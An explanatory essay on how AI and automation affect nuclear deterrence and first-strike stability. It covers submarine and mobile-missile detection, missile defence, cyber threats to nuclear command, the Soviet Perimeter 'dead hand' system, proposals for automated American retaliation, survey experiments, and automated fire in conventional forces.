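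The sceptics have better evidence. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, point out that the Chinese claim depends on many layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on how each target sounds. Horowitz found that the network was still in research and prototyping. He thinks AI is unlikely to make the oceans transparent because underwater communication is so difficult.

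Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI as ways to detect submarines. Only the use of AI to process passive sonar (listening for a submarine without sending out a signal) clearly improved detection. Sanchez judged this improvement incremental and a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is also making submarines harder to detect, by shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it studied.

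Underwater drones might in principle follow submarines, but they face the same limits. O'Connor's *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (2026) reports that the US Navy's largest underwater drone, the Orca, is about five years late. Stefanick (2025) argues that a navy can also use new detection technology to protect its own submarines, and expects protection to improve faster than the threat. The limits on tracking submarines come mostly from physics, so better algorithms would not remove them. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) reached much the same view, though only "for now".

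Still, how safe a submarine is depends on whose it is, who is hunting it and where, as Cote (2019) observes. Britain normally has one missile submarine on patrol, so an enemy would need to find only that one. British and Chinese submarines also have to pass through known narrow waters. Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that even there a hunter would need so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well as AI.

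### Mobile missiles

Missiles on trucks are easier to see than submarines, and AI can search images from drones and satellites much faster than people can. But an attacker has to find nearly all of them at once. Suppose Aran has 50 mobile launchers and Belmark has a 95 per cent chance of locating each. If those chances are independent, Belmark finds all 50 only 8 per cent of the time. With a 99 per cent chance per launcher, it finds all 50 61 per cent of the time, so the last few points of accuracy matter far more than the earlier ones.

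Horowitz points out that besides finding launchers, the attacker must track every one of them across a large country, pass their locations to its weapons and hit the launchers before they move, while the owner is trying to hide them. He accepts that the danger would be greater if AI, communications and strike weapons all progressed faster than most experts expect.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes how American and Israeli strikes in the 2026 war against Iran, guided by AI-aided intelligence, killed the country's supreme leader and many of his commanders and severely reduced its capacity to make missiles. It warns that this success could tempt the United States to use similar methods against nuclear forces before they launch. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so its attackers could miss some targets without risking a nuclear response from it. If an attacker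 missed two of a nuclear power's 50 launchers, it might lose two cities.

### Missile defence

A missile defence can increase the advantage of striking first, even though it destroys only weapons that have already been fired, because a first strike leaves fewer warheads to intercept. Suppose Aran can intercept 40 warheads. If Belmark strikes first and has 720 warheads left for Aran's cities, the defence makes little difference. If Aran strikes first and only 48 of Belmark's warheads survive, the defence can stop most of the retaliation.

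| Belmark's submarines | Aran's ratio without a defence | Aran's ratio with 40 interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Found | 0.16 | 0.03 |

A modest defence matters much more against an enemy that lacks a secure second strike than against one that has it. Kent and Thaler (1990) applied their method to the superpowers in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* and concluded that a nationwide defence on either side would generally erode stability.

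The United States is now trying to build a nationwide missile defence called Golden Dome. President Donald Trump ordered it in January 2025 to counter missiles from any adversary, including major powers, with some of the interceptors in space. The same order promised to guarantee America's own second-strike capability. Russian and Chinese planners fear that such a defence might take away theirs.

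Cost is the best reason to doubt that Golden Dome will make a first strike on Russia any safer. The foreword to Kent's *Thinking About America's Defense* recounts that in the 1960s he led a Pentagon study of every way to limit the damage from a Soviet attack. The study found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such investment with a larger attack for less money. If that still holds, Golden Dome will not make a first strike safer. However, the other side would have to build more missiles, which is slow and expensive, and a country with a small arsenal may not manage it before the next crisis. Nobody has tested a nationwide defence against a large attack, so both sides will have to guess how well it works. A cautious country considering a first strike would assume that its own defence will fail, while a cautious rival would assume that the same defence will work.

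### Raids on bomber bases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used small drones to attack air bases deep inside Russia, damaging or destroying long-range bombers that also form part of Russia's nuclear forces. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed roughly half of those. The raid showed that a state with no nuclear weapons and a much smaller budget than its enemy can destroy part of a nuclear arsenal.

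Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers did not bring it close to being able to disarm Russia, which keeps most of its long-range warheads on land-based missiles and submarines. Bombers parked in the open have always been the easiest part of a nuclear force to destroy, and shelters and better guards would protect them against small drones. Russia's published doctrine allows nuclear use if an attack on critical military sites threatens its ability to retaliate, but Russia responded to this attack with conventional missiles and drones.

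There is at least one other recent case. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) states that India attacked infrastructure connected to nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan, and warns that autonomous weapons could provoke nuclear retaliation by attacking similar targets. Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons either. Two cases of restraint are encouraging, but neither victim had reason to think the raid was the start of a nuclear first strike. A similar raid during a confrontation between Russia and the United States would be harder to interpret, especially if Russia could not tell who had launched it.

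### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

The network that carries launch orders is the clearest example of an all-or-nothing vulnerability, because a cyberattack on it could disable many weapons at once. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a wargame to study how people behave when they can launch such an attack or fear that the enemy can. They ran the game 115 times with 580 players, including soldiers, officials, academics and students.

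Teams of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. Each team randomly received one of four briefings. Some teams learned that they had an exploit, a cyber weapon with a high chance of stopping the enemy from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Others learned that the enemy had the same weapon against them. The remaining teams learned both facts or neither.

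In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and took over a border region, and no team chose a nuclear attack. In the second, the neighbour invaded and readied its nuclear forces, and 21 per cent of the teams that had only the exploit chose a nuclear attack, as did 11 per cent of those with both the exploit and the vulnerability. No team without an exploit did so.

The results run against the idea that fear drives a first strike. Of the players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second thought it had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. More worryingly, some teams tried to get round the vulnerability by letting junior commanders or machines order retaliation.

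Teams with the exploit were bolder. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of those with only the exploit used it, as did 92 per cent of those that were also vulnerable. Forty-three teams wrote plans to destroy or disable the enemy's nuclear forces. All but four of these plans included a cyberattack, which 19 teams combined with other means, such as air strikes. The briefings described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same uncertain language, but players tended to trust their own weapon and play down the enemy's. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans.

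The percentages for nuclear attack rest on few cases. If the four groups were about equal in size, 21 per cent was roughly six teams and 11 per cent roughly three, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The players faced no live opponent, and only 16 per cent said they had nuclear expertise. Schneider and colleagues also made the exploit more powerful than they thought likely in practice, so that if it had no effect in the game, they could be confident a weaker one wouldn't either. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how an apparent advantage changes people's plans than of how often real cabinets would choose nuclear war.

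Schneider's later article, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), gives the main reason to doubt that anyone will get such an exploit. An attacker would need to disable a large part of the nuclear forces or their command network at once. Warning networks have too many different sensors for one attack to blind them. The weapons are more exposed because many states now have fewer launchers and bombers, but disabling many weapons at once could mean tampering with their components years in advance. Command posts are the most fragile part because they are few and have few links to the rest, but they are very hard to break into. Earlier research found little sign that real cyber operations make crises more violent.

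The article is less reassuring about AI. Combining data from many sensors makes a warning system less dependent on any one of them, but it concentrates the analysis in a few large centres. Schneider considers planting false data in those centres the most dangerous kind of cyberattack, because a small manipulation could lead operators to distrust everything they see. She proposes spreading out the network and adding alternative routes, partly so that an attacker can never be sure an exploit will work, which is the kind of uncertainty that held people back in the wargame.

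### Confidence and fact

If most of these threats are weaker than they sound, the large nuclear powers should have less to fear. Horowitz and colleagues argued that a state confident in its second strike has little need for speed or automation. In a more recent article, Horowitz adds that leaders dislike giving up control over whether a war escalates. He suggests that confidence in a second strike helps explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks, while Russia, which sees its conventional forces as weaker, has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might find automation even more tempting.

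The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it depends on confidence, which can be misplaced. In the RAND-style example, Aran would lose 71 per cent of its cities by striking first if Belmark's submarines were hidden and 15 per cent if it could find them all. Suppose Aran's admirals have a new tracking system that doesn't work, but they give it an even chance of working. They would then expect to lose 43 per cent of the cities by striking first. A first strike would seem worthwhile at a 47 per cent chance of attack, down from 78 per cent, even though Belmark's submarines would be as safe as before.

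Horowitz expects errors of this kind to be most common soon after a technology arrives, when people believe it works better than it does. Military AI is arguably at that stage now. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) had already tried to add human judgement to RAND's calculations, reasoning that leaders might strike because they felt compelled to, regardless of the calculated results.

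A state with a secure second strike therefore has to convince both itself and its rival that it has one. Stefanick makes this point about submarines, whose need for secrecy makes it particularly hard to convince a rival. It is just as hard for the state to check whether its own confidence is justified, because a rival that had learned to follow its submarines would have good reason to keep that secret.

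## Automatic nuclear retaliation as a deterrent

A state whose forces would survive a first strike can retaliate, but its enemy may still doubt that it would. Suppose Belmark has destroyed most of Aran's missiles and several of its cities. Aran's president can still order the submarines to fire. That would save nobody, and Belmark might respond by destroying Aran's remaining cities. The threat to retaliate might have prevented the attack, but carrying out the threat afterwards gains nothing.

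Despite this doubt, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) accept in *Delegating Destruction* that nuclear weapons seem to deter major nuclear attacks on their owner's homeland, because retaliation for such an attack is likely. The doubt is greater when less is at stake. President Charles de Gaulle of France, for example, asked whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris.

### Threats that leave something to chance

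Schelling argued that a threat can work even if nobody would carry it out on purpose. In *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their paper, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) retell his example of two mountain climbers on one rope. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But one of them can move closer to the edge, where he might slip, and the other may give in before that happens. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

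Suppose Belmark would gain 1 by seizing the disputed strait and lose 100 in a nuclear war. It would not believe a threat by Aran to start such a war over a strait. But if Aran's alerts and patrols create a 2 per cent risk that the seizure leads to nuclear war by accident, Belmark can expect to lose 2 for a gain of 1. Aran runs the same risk of war, so the two sides are competing over who will tolerate more risk.

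A leader can also give up the power to back down. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. States can limit their own choices less drastically, such as by giving junior officers the authority to launch or making public threats that would be embarrassing to abandon, but a person must still decide to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automated system comes closer to throwing away the wheel, because a computer won't take into account that retaliation is suicidal unless someone has programmed it to. Even then, people have to build the system, switch it on and refrain from overriding it.

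Automation can address doubts about whether Aran's leaders could retaliate and whether they would choose to. Suppose Belmark thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Aran's leaders and their communications would survive a first strike, and an 80 per cent chance that surviving leaders would order retaliation. Suppose also that any automatic system would work 90 per cent of the time.

| Aran's arrangement | Chance of retaliation |
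|---|---|
| Only the leaders can order it | 48% |
| The leaders decide if they survive, and a system retaliates if they do not | 84% |
| A system always retaliates, whatever the leaders want | 90% |

A dead hand is a system that retaliates, or passes on the authority to retaliate, only if the leadership has been destroyed. In this example, it provides most of the extra certainty of retaliation and leaves surviving leaders free to hold back.

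### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built such a system, Perimeter, because it feared that a sudden attack would kill its leaders before they could order a reply. The most detailed early account is by Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, who interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system and checked key details with American officials. Combined with the description by Schwartz and Horowitz, it gives this sequence:

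1. **Activation.** In a crisis, the general staff sends a message to a radio station in a bunker near Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, so the station can now work without further orders.
2. **Sensors.** Instruments watch for the radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. **Contact.** If they detect one, the system checks whether its link to the leadership still works. If the link is dead, it assumes that the leaders are too.
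4. **Transfer.** Authority to launch passes to a small duty crew in a protected bunker.
5. **Launch.** A low-frequency radio signal sets off command rockets up to 600 miles away. They fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, transmitting the order to fire.

American intelligence watched a test on 13 November 1984 but at first noticed nothing unusual. The radio station sent its order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, which relayed it in flight to a missile in Kazakhstan. Forty minutes after the first launch, that missile left its silo and flew to a target area in Kamchatka.

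Sources disagree mainly about what the crew does. Blair wrote that it only carries out "certain mechanical procedures", that everything else is automatic, and that the signal can fire missiles without their local crews. Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, maintain that people were to be fully involved whatever happened. If the crew can refuse, one of its members could do what Petrov did in 1983. But the crew would be cut off underground, with instruments indicating a nuclear attack on their country, and would have much less reason for doubt than he had.

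Perimeter, the "dead hand", was also only one of two triggers for the command rockets, according to Vitalii Kataev, a former Soviet official interviewed for a 1995 Pentagon-funded study. The National Security Archive has published the study's interviews with former Soviet officials.

Official information about the present state of Russia's Dead Hand system is scarce. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) reports that the Russian defence ministry dates the system's introduction to 1986, and that the commander of the missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still on duty. General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, later said in an interview that Russia had modernised it, according to *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, a translation of a Russian news item. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Vladimir Putin told officials in 2020 to keep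 upgrading nuclear command however modern it already was, though he was speaking of the whole network.

Perimeter needs much stronger evidence than launch on warning does, because a nuclear weapon must appear to have exploded and the leaders must appear to be lost. Suppose the sensors have a 1 per cent chance of wrongly reporting an explosion during a crisis, and the link to the leadership has a 5 per cent chance of failing. If these faults are independent, both occur in one crisis in 2,000, leaving the crew as the last safeguard. If half of the false reports come from something that also cuts the link, such as an earthquake or heavy conventional bombing, both occur in about one crisis in 200.

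Perimeter may even have made a mistaken launch less likely. A Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning could activate it and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* suggests that this would make it a way to ride out an attack. The argument is sensible, but Russian policy shows little sign of this effect. Blair reported in 1993 that Russia still kept thousands of warheads ready for immediate launch. Yesin praised the modernised system, but said in the same interview that Russia would have to adopt pre-emptive strikes if the United States put missiles in Europe.

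The United States had its own way of retaliating without the president. Blair says that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, senior commanders had authority to order a nuclear response if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. The United States also had rockets that could broadcast launch orders. Reiner and Wehsener report that it never combined these into a dead hand because it feared accidents.

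### AI in nuclear command today

No public evidence shows that the United States, Russia or China has given an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. It is less clear what lesser roles, if any, each has given AI in its nuclear forces.

The American network already contains older forms of automation. Reiner and Wehsener identified 99 of its parts from public sources, out of as many as 240, and asked specialists which might use deep learning, AI that learns patterns from large amounts of data. They judged about 39 per cent to be plausible candidates, mainly for processing signals and carrying communications. If the network has 240 parts and the same share applies to all of them, more than 90 would be candidates. This is an estimate of what might be possible, and none of the designers they spoke to had said they planned to use deep learning.

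Seven years later, nuclear AI does not seem to be a priority for the Pentagon. Scharre and his co-author Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear AI was "taking a back seat" to AI for planning, intelligence and office work, although some work continued, such as protecting nuclear command from cyberattack. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* reports that a US defence law for 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

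AI could still affect those decisions indirectly. The Pentagon plans to connect its nuclear and conventional command networks, so an AI summary of a conventional battle might shape what a president believes about a nuclear threat. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* quotes Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's AI centre, warning that such summaries "may create false confidence" in the information leaders receive.

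Claims about Russia are harder to check. Ryabikhin mentions an unconfirmed report that Perimeter's central component runs on AI software, but "AI" could mean anything from a 1980s rule-based program to a modern neural network. He also describes a newer command system that can send orders directly to missile launchers, which would leave fewer people between the order and the launch. Unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, Russia has made no public commitment to human control.

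The public record on China mostly covers the warning and decision-support software described earlier. China agreed with the United States in 2024 that people should control the use of nuclear weapons. But *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, finds that states have not settled what "human control" means. Some definitions might allow a leader to approve a plan written by software, based on evidence selected by software.

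### The case for an American dead hand

The best-known argument for automating nuclear retaliation further is *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, by the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019). It is based on the shrinking time between warning and impact. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive undetected and destroy part of the command network before the main attack. An enemy that expected such a strike to work could be tempted to try it in a crisis.

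They consider three ways out that do not involve AI, and find serious faults in each:

- The United States could build forces that are harder to destroy, such as missiles on trucks and trains, and plan to retaliate after an attack. It would have to accept many American deaths and perhaps the loss of its leaders.
- It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, which they call contrary to American values.
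- It could place its own missiles close to its rivals, so that they faced the same danger and agreed to arms control. If one of them refused to negotiate, a race for first-strike dominance might follow.

Their fourth option is a system in which the president decides in advance how to respond to various attacks. AI would then detect an attack, choose the matching response and direct the forces. In their follow-up article for War on the Rocks, they explain that a new president would work through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime. The system would only remind the president of the earlier choice in manual mode, but would carry it out in automatic mode. During a crisis the president could switch it to automatic and tell the enemy.

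The proposal is strongest as a criticism of the present arrangement. Presidents do not take part in the regular exercises, so a president ordering a nuclear launch would be doing it for the first time, within minutes, while aides rushed them to safety. A decision made calmly months earlier might well be better, and it would be just as much the president's own. In the follow-up, several algorithms of different design would assess each signal to guard against error, and a person would step in if their results differed.

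These safeguards are weaker than they look. Suppose each of three algorithms mistakes one ambiguous event in 1,000 for an attack. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together once in a billion such events. If a tenth of each one's errors come from a flaw all three share, perhaps because they learned from the same simulations, they are wrong together once in 10,000 events. If the algorithms disagree, the decision goes back to a person who has even less time than before.

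### Replies to Lowther and McGiffin

*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) argues that the new Russian weapons have not changed the balance much. Over a long distance, the Avangard hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more time, although they can't tell where it will land. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can reach coastal cities but not the headquarters of US Strategic Command in Nebraska. Submarines with cruise missiles could also threaten Washington during the Cold War, and the United States coped by dispersing its leaders. O'Brien is persuasive about particular weapons, but he admits that a surprise cruise missile attack on Washington remains possible.

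*Strangelove redux* (Field 2019) reports Horowitz's broader objection that a state with a secure second strike does not need such speed. Lowther and McGiffin reply that a second strike means the country has already suffered a first one. That is true, but their system would not intercept any warheads. If it failed to deter an attack, the United States would retaliate sooner, but just as many Americans would die.

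O'Brien also doubts that software could interpret the evidence reliably. The best Go-playing program, which Lowther and McGiffin mention, always has the position of every piece on the board. In a crisis, however, an enemy would feed American sensors misleading data, and once fighting started it might destroy the sensors and the links between them. An automated system could launch by mistake if it treated those losses as signs of attack, or miss a real attack if it ignored them. The great improvements in AI since 2019 do not prevent an enemy from disabling sensors.

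There are cheaper ways to protect the president's ability to respond. O'Brien lists mobile command posts, duplicate communications and aerial refuelling for the president's aircraft. A president could also leave a sealed letter on each missile submarine, telling its commander what to do if the government is gone. The letters would work like a very slow dead hand that does not depend on warning sensors and gives the crew time to find out what has happened.

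The most serious weakness of the American proposal is that it would act sooner than Perimeter. The system would respond to its own assessment of incoming weapons, which Lowther and McGiffin present as an advantage, but this would expose it to every false alarm that can affect launch on warning. Perimeter would wait for signs of an explosion. If the problem is that an attack might kill the president, a system that acts only after the president is dead would solve it with less risk.

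### Experiments on automated threats

A leader might also want automatic launch in order to take something from another state. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this use in three experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has a duty to help defend. Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

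In one version, people keep control of the launch, while in the other, Putin announces that AI will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect the NATO action. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order, and in the automated version, the system is switched on.

The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, and the second, in February 2024, had about 1,060. Each person read one version. The second experiment left out a sentence stressing that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, and this omission made an effect harder to find. In October 2024, 117 members of parliament read both versions in random order, with the second experiment's softer wording.

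| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed chance that Russia would launch if NATO acted | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change, about 39% in both versions |
| Support for acting anyway | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Believed chance of an accidental launch | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

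In the first experiment, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the ordinary threat, but support for defying the threat was between 42 and 47 per cent in both versions. Contrary to what Schwartz and Horowitz expected, automation did not make people see Russia as more threatening or want more military spending, perhaps because an explicit nuclear threat alarmed them whether or not it was automated.

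The politicians' answers are puzzling because they were more willing to back down from an automated threat, even though they found it no more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians avoided the worst outcome because they were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it. The politicians may also have thought that an automated threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them, and a nine-point change among 117 people amounts to only about ten people.

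The experiments are decent evidence that automation can make some people more cautious, an effect that Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call "meaningful but modest" in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. They do not show that a dead hand prevents first strikes. In the hypothetical scenario, Russia was using automation to keep conquered territory, and respondents knew for certain that the system existed. They were also in no danger when they answered.

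Automating retaliation could be disastrous if it reduces defiance only modestly, because a machine is much more likely than a leader to carry out the threat. Suppose that a target defies an ordinary threat in half of all crises, and the leader who made it launches in 5 per cent of those cases. Nuclear weapons are then used in 2.5 per cent of crises. If automation reduces defiance to 41 per cent, but the machine launches in 95 per cent of those cases, nuclear weapons are used in 39 per cent of crises. Automation would have to cut defiance to about 2.6 per cent to be no more dangerous than the ordinary threat.

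### When automation lowers the risk

Automating nuclear retaliation lowers the total risk of disaster only if it reduces the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than it adds to the yearly chance of a false launch. Suppose an automatic system cuts the chance of attack from 0.20 to 0.10 per cent a year but adds a 0.15 per cent yearly chance of a false launch. The total yearly risk then rises from 0.20 to 0.25 per cent, and the chance of a disaster over 50 years rises from 9.5 to 11.8 per cent.

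Other invented cases give different results.

| Situation | Chance of attack before | Chance of attack after | Change in chance of false launch | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.20% | 0.10% | +0.15 points | +0.05 points |
| Secure forces, perfect deterrence | 0.02% | 0% | +0.15 points | +0.13 points |
| Very vulnerable forces | 1.00% | 0.40% | +0.15 points | −0.45 points |
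| Dead hand that replaces launch on warning | 0.20% | 0.10% | −0.25 points | −0.35 points |

A state with secure forces has little to gain from automation because its chance of being attacked is already close to zero, but a state with vulnerable forces might gain a good deal. The last row is the best case for a system like Perimeter, but it requires the state to give up launch on warning, which Russia apparently did not do.

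Nobody can measure the chances of a false launch or a deliberate attack well enough to settle a real case. Engineers would need about 2,000 years of operation without a false launch to reject a rate of 0.15 per cent a year with 95 per cent confidence. The chance of a deliberate attack is at least as uncertain. A government that automated retaliation would certainly be adding a new way for a war to start, in return for a benefit it could only guess at.

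### Two automatic systems facing each other

The test also leaves out the enemy's response. Suppose Aran has an automatic system that launches when its sensors report an attack, and that has a 0.15 per cent chance each year of launching by mistake. If Belmark's leaders control their own weapons, they might hold back half the time, perhaps because only a few missiles are coming and Aran's president is on the phone explaining the mistake. If Belmark has the same kind of system, it will launch when its sensors report the missiles, whatever Aran's president says.

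| Automatic systems | Yearly chance of a false launch | Chance that the other side replies | Yearly chance of a war by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aran only | 0.15% | 50% | 0.075% |
| Aran and Belmark | 0.30% | 100% | 0.30% |

When Belmark automates, the danger quadruples, because there are now two sources of false launches and each false launch is sure to bring a reply. Belmark might overlook a third of this increase if it counted only the false launches that its own system would add. That third consists of wars started by Aran's false launches that Belmark's leaders would previously have prevented by holding back.

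Aran's system would also treat Belmark's reply as a new attack. Checking a second sensor would not prevent this, because the attack would be real.

Two dead hands like Perimeter would be less tightly linked. A stray missile would not trigger Belmark's system if its leaders were still alive and in contact with their forces, so they could choose to wait, but they would lose that choice if the missile hit the capital. An enemy that wanted to keep a war limited would therefore have to avoid hitting the other side's leaders and communications, even in a conventional attack.

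In the game of chicken, throwing out the steering wheel works only if the other driver sees it happen and can still steer. If both drivers do it at the same moment, they crash. Two states that automate nuclear retaliation in secret, or in a hurry during the same crisis, would be in that position.

### Secrecy and bluffing

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks the country, but an American bomber sets out before the Soviets have announced that the machine exists. Strangelove complains to the Soviet ambassador that the machine is pointless if they keep it a secret, since it can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it.

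The Soviet Union nevertheless kept Perimeter secret for years, which suggests that its main purpose was to reassure Soviet leaders that someone would avenge them rather than to frighten the United States. Lowther and McGiffin say that once the United States learned of the system, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly. If so, Perimeter began to deter attacks on the leadership only after the United States discovered it.

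Announcing a system creates a different problem, because a state can announce one it has not built. In the original example, a successful bluff would bring the whole 0.10-point fall in the chance of attack without the 0.15-point rise in the chance of a false launch. A bluff can also work on an enemy that doubts it. Belmark stood to gain 1 from the strait and lose 100 in a war, so it would do better to stay away if it thought there was even a 2 per cent chance that Aran had a working system that would respond to the seizure.

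Outsiders could hardly check a state's claim that its nuclear retaliation is automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that no state would hand over the source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. A test like the one in 1984 can show that the rockets and radios work, but not whether the system is on during a crisis. They think the claim would be more believable from a leader who was losing a war or was known to distrust the army. Being caught in a lie would make later threats less believable.

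A state that really built the system would have good reason to keep an off switch and deny having one. Aran would be safer if its president could stop a mistaken launch, but Belmark would fear the system less if it knew that the president could. Belmark would have to plan for the possibility that there was no switch, and might respond by building a real automatic system, even if Aran had only pretended to build one.

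## Clashes between unmanned forces and the path to nuclear use

As far as the public record shows, no state lets a machine launch nuclear weapons without any human involvement, and even Russia's Perimeter system needs its duty crew. But automated fire is routine at lower levels of conflict. If automation ever helps to start a nuclear war, the first shots may well come from an air-defence battery or a drone.

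### What already fires without a fresh decision

The oldest examples are close-range defences on warships. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980, can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself once the crew switches it to automatic. A sea-skimming missile may appear over the horizon only a minute or so before it hits, so a captain who had to approve each burst would often be too late.

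| Kind of force | What software does without a fresh decision | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Close-range guns on ships and at bases | Finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles | Whether to switch on automatic mode |
| Air-defence missiles such as Patriot | Classifies aircraft and missiles and, in automatic mode, fires at those it classifies as threats | Which mode to use, and whether to stop a launch |
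| Attack drones | Steers some drones onto the target after jamming cuts the radio link | Usually, which target to attack |
| Cyber defence | Blocks hostile traffic and cuts off infected computers | Whether to attack the source, as far as outsiders know |

The war in Ukraine has brought automation into attack as well as defence. Jamming cuts many drones off from their pilots, so both sides have given some drones software that tracks a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone through the last stretch of its flight. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a newer Russian drone, the V2U, could also search for and choose targets itself, though this claim comes from Russia's opponent. In the 2026 war against Iran, the AI that drew most attention helped American staff pick targets. People apparently still ordered the strikes, but such software lets them order many more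 in a day.

Warnings of attack also pass through software. Ariga (2026), in *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance*, describes how a warning of a missile launch over the Korean Peninsula would probably pass through automated processing and several data links before it reached a person. Each layer speeds up the warning and gives an attacker another place to interfere with it.

Destroying incoming weapons adds little to the loop gain between two forces, which is how strongly each side's strikes provoke strikes from the other. The main danger is therefore software that fires at an aircraft, a launcher or a radar, whether or not anyone intended it to.

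### How a supervised defence shot down its own side

On 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery mistakenly shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. On 2 April, FlightGlobal reports, a Patriot battery made a similar mistake and killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In both cases the battery had a human crew, and the system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile.

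CNAS (2017) describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries had weak links to other radars, and sometimes to their own headquarters, so crews had little other information to check their screens against. The operating procedure was "largely automatic", and the army had trained operators to trust the software.

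The Board thought this design necessary for heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were flying. In 30 days, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles and probably destroyed them all. The batteries also engaged two friendly aircraft by mistake. That is about one mistake per 20,000 sorties, but it means that two of the 11 targets engaged, or 18 per cent, were friendly. The table shows how that share would change with the same number of mistakes but different numbers of enemy missiles.

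| Enemy missiles engaged | Friendly aircraft engaged | Share of engagements that were mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0 | 2 | 100% |

The last row describes a crisis in which nobody has attacked yet. Every engagement is therefore a mistake, however accurate the system is, and may destroy one of the other side's aircraft.

The Board recommended giving operators more control. This would probably have saved lives in Iraq, but under a heavy attack the crew might not have time for the extra checks.

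### The pressure to delegate

Suppose Aran and Belmark each have 20 drone launchers within range of the other's. A launcher can fire every 30 seconds, and each shot has a 50% chance of destroying its target. If both sides fire freely, they are evenly matched. If Aran's crews need a minute to get approval and Belmark's launchers fire at once, Belmark fires two volleys before Aran can reply. The first leaves Aran with about 10 launchers and the second leaves it with two or three, while Belmark still has all 20.

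How much a side loses by waiting depends on how quickly the enemy can do damage. If Belmark's weapons took 20 minutes to arrive, Aran would lose almost nothing by waiting a minute.

Horowitz examined this pressure in *When Speed Kills* (2019). GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of his talk on the subject, emphasizes that autonomous weapons may act faster and that people may have less control over what they do. Each side wants the weapons for their speed, but the reduced control makes them risky to own. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, he warned that fighting at machine speed can hasten defeat as well as victory. He saw a potentially large risk to crisis stability from automating conventional forces, compared with "some risk" from automating early warning.

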